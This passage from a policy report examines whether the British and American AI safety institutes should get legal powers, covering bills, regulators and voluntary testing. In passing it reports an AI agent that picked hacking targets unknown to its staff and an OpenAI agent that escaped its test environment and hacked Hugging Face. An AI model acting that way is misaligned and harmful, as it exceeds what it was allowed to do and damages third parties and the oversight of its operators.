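The Cabinet Office became responsible for the institute only a few days before the attacks began. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, and got no immediate answer. The Act was written for people who break into computers, and its offences generally depend on what a person knew, intended or was reckless about. That is hard to apply when an AI agent chose the target and the staff running it did not know. Parliament can question ministers about the test afterwards, but no outside body had to approve its design beforehand.

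An aviation regulator would face the same objection if it investigated a crash that its own oversight may have contributed to, so a separate body with legal powers usually investigates crashes. Britain has no such body for AI tests.

### The institute and British regulators

Britain also has no general AI regulator. Existing regulators apply the laws they enforce to AI in their fields. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, Ofcom enforces online safety law, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks and other financial firms. The institute can give them evidence, but it cannot direct them, and they don't need its approval to act.

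No British regulator is publicly known to have opened a case, issued an order or imposed a penalty because of the institute's findings, although some advice may have passed in private. The institute also studies different things from those the regulators control. It usually examines what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has put it to a particular use, while a regulator can usually act only when a company in its field may have broken a rule. The Zero Energy finding, for example, matters to banks, hospitals and power companies, but none of their regulators decides whether OpenAI may release a model. The public response came from the NCSC, which advises organisations on security and does not regulate AI developers.

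The institute's work on particular harms is easier for regulators to use. In 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models help with fraud and cybercrime, which could help a financial regulator judge whether a bank's defences are out of date. Its research on sexual abuse images overlaps with Ofcom's duties. So far, though, the government has named the Home Office as the criminal misuse team's partner, and that ministry can propose new offences but does not regulate AI companies.

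The reorganisation of July 2026 probably made cooperation harder, since online safety policy is now with the culture department and the institute is with the Cabinet Office. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported at the time that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the ICO.

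## Whether to give the institutes legal powers: bills and arguments

The British and American institutes test unreleased models only with companies' consent, and during 2026 legislators in both countries proposed laws that could change this. A law can secure an institute's existence, fund it, or give it the right to test models or block their release. The main American bill on the institute would secure its existence and fund it. Most of the proposals to compel companies would give that power to ministers or another department.

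### Writing the American institute into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the American institute in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though President Trump gave the institute a different name three months later.

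Congress authorises spending in one law and appropriates the money in another, and an agency can spend only what Congress appropriates. For 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute. The bill would therefore allow the institute's budget to double to $20 million but would not guarantee it. Even $20 million would be only about a quarter of what the British institute seems to spend.

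Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the institute needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried that a fight over the amount could hold up the bill. Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because with more money and few experts, the institute could buy computing time and run more automated tests but would struggle with the slower work of attacking safeguards or judging answers about weapons.

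Roll Call's account of the institute bill mentions no right to demand a model or delay a release. Several other bills the committee approved that day take the same approach. They would have NIST write voluntary guidelines on federal data, develop voluntary resources for documenting models, and run a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws. The institute bill probably won every vote partly because it placed no requirements on companies.

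### The price of a wider law

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also published a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that it would write existing federal programmes, including the institute, into law. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

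In return, the draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would override them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are obvious candidates for the freeze, since both regulate frontier developers directly. If the freeze covered them, developers could stop publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents to the states. Whether the public would be safer depends on what the auditors could see, what they had to publish, and what happened when a developer failed an audit.

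House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The separate bill on the institute avoids this dispute. But supporters of pre-emption have a reason to keep the institute and pre-emption in one bill, because members who want to protect the institute might then accept pre-emption despite disliking it.

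### American proposals with compulsion in them

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several go beyond voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would also impose mandatory requirements (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

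The clearest right to block a model is in a bipartisan bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to be able to shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in certain emergencies. The department would need advice on whether a model was dangerous. The institute already shares methods with the department and could give that advice, but Homeland Security would make the decision.

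The summer's incidents gave such bills more support. After an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). That month Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

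Anthropic was confidentially circulating its own draft bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

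A court hearing would fix one fault of the export order that shut down Anthropic's models in June, because the government would have to show a judge its evidence. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet before a release. Testers can show that a model can break into a hardened network but may not be able to show that anyone is about to use it that way. The government could therefore lose the case even if the institute is right about the danger.

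Members also try to attach measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The December text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a forestry act and a water resources act, and a clause on the institute could pass in the same way. The effort reported in September, however, concerned competition law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes a proposal that would presumably let rival developers agree on safety measures without breaking antitrust rules. This might help with the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its commitment to pause, but it would give the institute no new powers.

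None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Britain's promise, and a clause in a cyber bill

SCL reported that the British government had earlier promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models and a statutory footing for UK AISI that would leave testing voluntary.

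Ministers later played down the need for new rules. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that regulation of nearly all AI systems should apply to how people use them, and that existing regulators can do this. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that UK AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions.

The tone had changed by 12 October, when Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." The government chose to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan told Parliament the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers were considering how the bill could cover the loss of control over AI and the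 reporting of near misses.

The government proposed a new clause that month. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and may read it more broadly than ministers intend. Smith also objects that the government introduced it at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

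Even on this broad reading, the clause would probably not give UK AISI what it most lacks, which is access to unreleased models. A company becomes a critical supplier because an essential service depends on it, and no service depends on an unreleased model. The power would also belong to the government, which could ask the institute to do the testing. Still, this would be a large change for Britain, where ministers have had no AI law under which to demand access to a model.

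Some peers want to go further and give ministers emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed measures including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants an international convention on AI safety, and asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

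The table sets out the main proposals.

| Proposal | Last reported stage | What it would give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House Science Committee bill (US) | Committee approval, June 2026 | Existence for the institute, and permission for Congress to fund it at $20 million a year |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Draft, June 2026 | Existence for the institute, and audits of four developers twice a year |
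| Lieu's bill (US) | Announced July 2026 | A right for Homeland Security to shut down models in emergencies |
| American AI Security Act (US) | Introduced September 2026 | Mandatory requirements |
| Anthropic's draft (US) | Leaked October 2026 | A right for the government to block a model if it can persuade a court |
| Statutory footing for UK AISI | Promised | Existence, with testing still voluntary |
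| Clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Proposed October 2026 | Rights for the government to inspect and test, with penalties for refusal |

### The case for leaving testing voluntary

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of voluntary testing, and the president's June order rules out using its testing process as a licensing scheme. The administration's main argument is that voluntary testing is faster, because an institute and a company can start work as soon as they agree and can change a test the week after it stops being useful. The record partly supports this. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix two flaws that the American institute found in ChatGPT Agent, whereas the EU could not enforce its AI Act's rules on models until two years after the Act came into force.

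AI is changing quickly, which is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. UK AISI's estimate of how fast AI hacking ability grows has changed within months. Speed is a weaker argument against a right of access, because a legislature could require companies to give the institute access to a model and let the institute choose the tests. Voluntary testing can also be rushed, as when UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

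Smith makes a related argument about how quickly British users get new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain depends on foreign models, including for finding and fixing security flaws, so delays do harm. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so other rules or ordinary business decisions must explain its 7%. If the AI Act accounted for the whole four-point difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected about one release in 25.

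Another argument for voluntary testing is that companies may tell a tester more if it can't punish them. British officials took this view in 2023, when they chose to keep good relations with the companies rather than confront them over access. This is the strongest argument for voluntary testing because it fits the work of 2025 well. That year, OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal rules on biological misuse, and Anthropic provided live scores from its classifiers. A company that expected a fine might have sent only what the law required, and only after legal review.

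But this candour depends on the whole government, so keeping the institute without legal powers doesn't protect it if the parent department has them. The Anthropic export-control case made this clear to American developers. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the voluntary process to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results.

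Supporters of a purely technical institute also value neutrality. South Korea's first director stressed that his institute was not a regulator, and the British government said the same when it founded UK AISI. A tester who must defend penalties in court may hesitate to publish uncertain results, or may choose tests that are easy to defend over the most informative ones. Yet having no powers has not kept the American institute out of politics. The commerce secretary presented its first report on DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates". And the EU AI Office, which has legal powers, still took part in the Network's third joint exercise.

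Legal powers might also make recruitment harder, because researchers join an institute to study new models and fewer of them might want to write legal decisions. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee names voluntary cooperation and access to talent as the two things that have made UK AISI's work possible, and Narayan says the institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. The American institute has no regulatory duties either, but it is tiny and has had trouble keeping a director. Pay, interesting work and stable leadership probably explain more of the difference between the two than legal powers do. A statute could harm recruitment, though, if it included a cap on experts like the one in the House bill.

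### The case for a statute

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, wants both institutes to become regulators. Its British proposal would give UK AISI authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Its American proposal would move the institute out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent agency with similar authority. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access to models among Britain's main gaps, but its summary does not propose making the institute a regulator.

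The most obvious benefit of legal powers is guaranteed access to models. Google shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after releasing it, which a legal duty could have prevented. Ministers have noticed that securing access without such a duty takes a lot of effort. Narayan described weeks of talks with companies and the American government, at a royal gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations, to "retain access" to models before release. He then confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

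A British statute would have helped less in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. The companies would have faced a British duty to share and an American request not to. Most would probably have tried to satisfy the American government first, since their headquarters, staff and computers are mainly in the United States. If Washington had used export controls, sharing the models could have been illegal. The statute would have given companies a reason to resist the request and Britain a stronger position in negotiations, but British law cannot guarantee access to models held in California.

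The United States offers some support for the argument that a statute helps an institute survive a change of government. The American institute survived President Trump's return in 2025 without one, but the new administration rewrote its tasks, and then its name changed twice. If the institute had been set up by statute, the president could not have changed anything fixed in the law without Congress. The protection depends on the wording. South Korea's statute, for example, permits an institute but does not require one. An American administration could also leave an institute set up by statute with few staff, and Congress could authorise $20 million and appropriate only half of it.

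A duty to publish could be the easiest useful reform. The American institute is not known to have published a full assessment of its own since July 2026. A legislature could require a summary of every evaluation within a fixed period, with a secret annex for details that would help attackers. To stop publishing, the government would then have to break the law or ask for it to be changed. Roll Call's coverage of the House bill does not mention such a duty. UK AISI publishes a lot without one, so a willing government doesn't need to be forced, but this is little evidence of what a future government would do.

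Supporters of a statute also want institutes to be independent of both companies and ministers. An institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to soften its report on the last one. A legal right of access would remove that reason, even if the institute could not fine anyone. Independence from ministers is harder because the governments that run the institutes also want to use the models. Three days after his June order on testing, President Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff.

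A regulator inside a government department can lose its parent department at short notice. ControlAI's British plan would have placed the new regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham abolished in July. An institute also needs to answer to someone other than ministers. In a letter of 7 September to UK AISI's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when MPs were away. A statute could require the director to give evidence and report to Parliament each year.

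### Does voluntary testing delay regulation?

Some critics think voluntary testing makes regulation less likely, because ministers can point to it whenever someone asks for a law. They could cite Britain, where the technology secretary answered a question about an AI bill in 2023 by referring to the Bletchley agreement on testing. The next government, under Labour, agreed that AI needed its own legislation. ControlAI notes that Labour's technology secretary had said the party would make the companies' commitments mandatory, but they were still voluntary in November 2026. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their agreements with the federal institute when California's legislature was about to vote on an AI bill.

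The usual reply is that a government must learn to test models before it can regulate them well. Narayan argues that government needs its own expertise so that it does not rely "solely on the companies developing these technologies". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that safety standards and the science of AI risk are still immature, and describes a debate over whether to create a frontier regulator soon or leave it to a later bill. A regulator that started in 2023 would have had few reliable tests to require. The Network's first exercise in 2024 showed that even a school maths test could give different scores when different testers ran it.

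The argument that testing is too immature to support legal powers was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. UK AISI has since tested dozens of leading models, and it can now show that a model can break into a hardened network. Any remaining delay in granting legal powers is mostly a political choice. Some of these powers also do not depend on mature science. A regulator needs a good test to decide whether a model is too dangerous, but it can demand an incident report or a copy of the model without one.

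The EU did the opposite and legislated early. It can compel access to models, but its safety team is small and it had not announced any evaluations by early December. Britain has experienced testers, but they have to ask permission for access. Neither approach has yet proved better, though Britain could probably pass a law on access faster than the EU could build a team like UK AISI.

### Designs in between

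A government could keep its institute as a technical adviser and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. The Tony Blair Institute thinks Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and mentions interim powers for ministers as a possibility. In the debate, the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He would rather leave the job to existing regulators, which would weigh AI risks against their duties on growth and innovation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament and informed by research must decide what risk is acceptable, which also suggests keeping testers and decision-makers apart.

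Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would preserve some of the candour that companies show a tester, but only if the law limited what the institute could pass on. US aviation has a similar arrangement, in which NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others. The harder case for an AI institute would be finding that an unreleased model could do serious damage. Companies would treat the institute as part of the regulator if it had to report such findings, but if it could stay silent, the regulator might approve or ignore a model that another public body knew to be dangerous. The government would also have to pay for two expert teams, since the regulator would need its own technical staff to judge the institute's advice.

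Another option is to require developers to provide access to a model, perhaps with its safeguards off and for a minimum number of days, but let them decide whether to release it. The Commons committee lists access to models and the power to stop deployment as separate gaps, so Parliament could fill one without the other. Mandatory access would address late or refused access, which is the problem institutes are publicly known to have had. No institute has publicly reported that a developer released a model against its advice.

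Mandatory access would cost a government less than a full regulator because it could build on the existing institute. Companies would bear more of the burden, through staff time, security risks and possible delays. Penalties would have to be large enough to deter companies, unlike South Korea's. If a company ignored a serious finding, the government could only publicize it or rely on older laws. In June 2026 the American government used export controls in such a dispute, and almost nobody was satisfied with the results.

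Governments could also rely on private evaluators that hold a public licence. Gillian Hadfield, the professor who praised the flexibility of the Seoul commitments, has long argued that governments should license private regulators and require companies to choose one. The audits in the Great American AI Act and the external auditors in the White House accord of September broadly resemble this approach, though Anthropic's draft would let evaluators work without a licence. The Commons committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

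Private evaluators could grow faster than a public body, pay higher salaries and charge their costs to developers. The main danger is that they would have a reason to please the developers who pay them, unless a public body assigned evaluators to developers or could revoke their licences. Tests that need classified knowledge would probably have to stay with government.

To decide who deserves a licence, the government would still need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The institutes could do that work without any power over developers. They could give each applicant a model whose weaknesses they already know and see how many the applicant finds.
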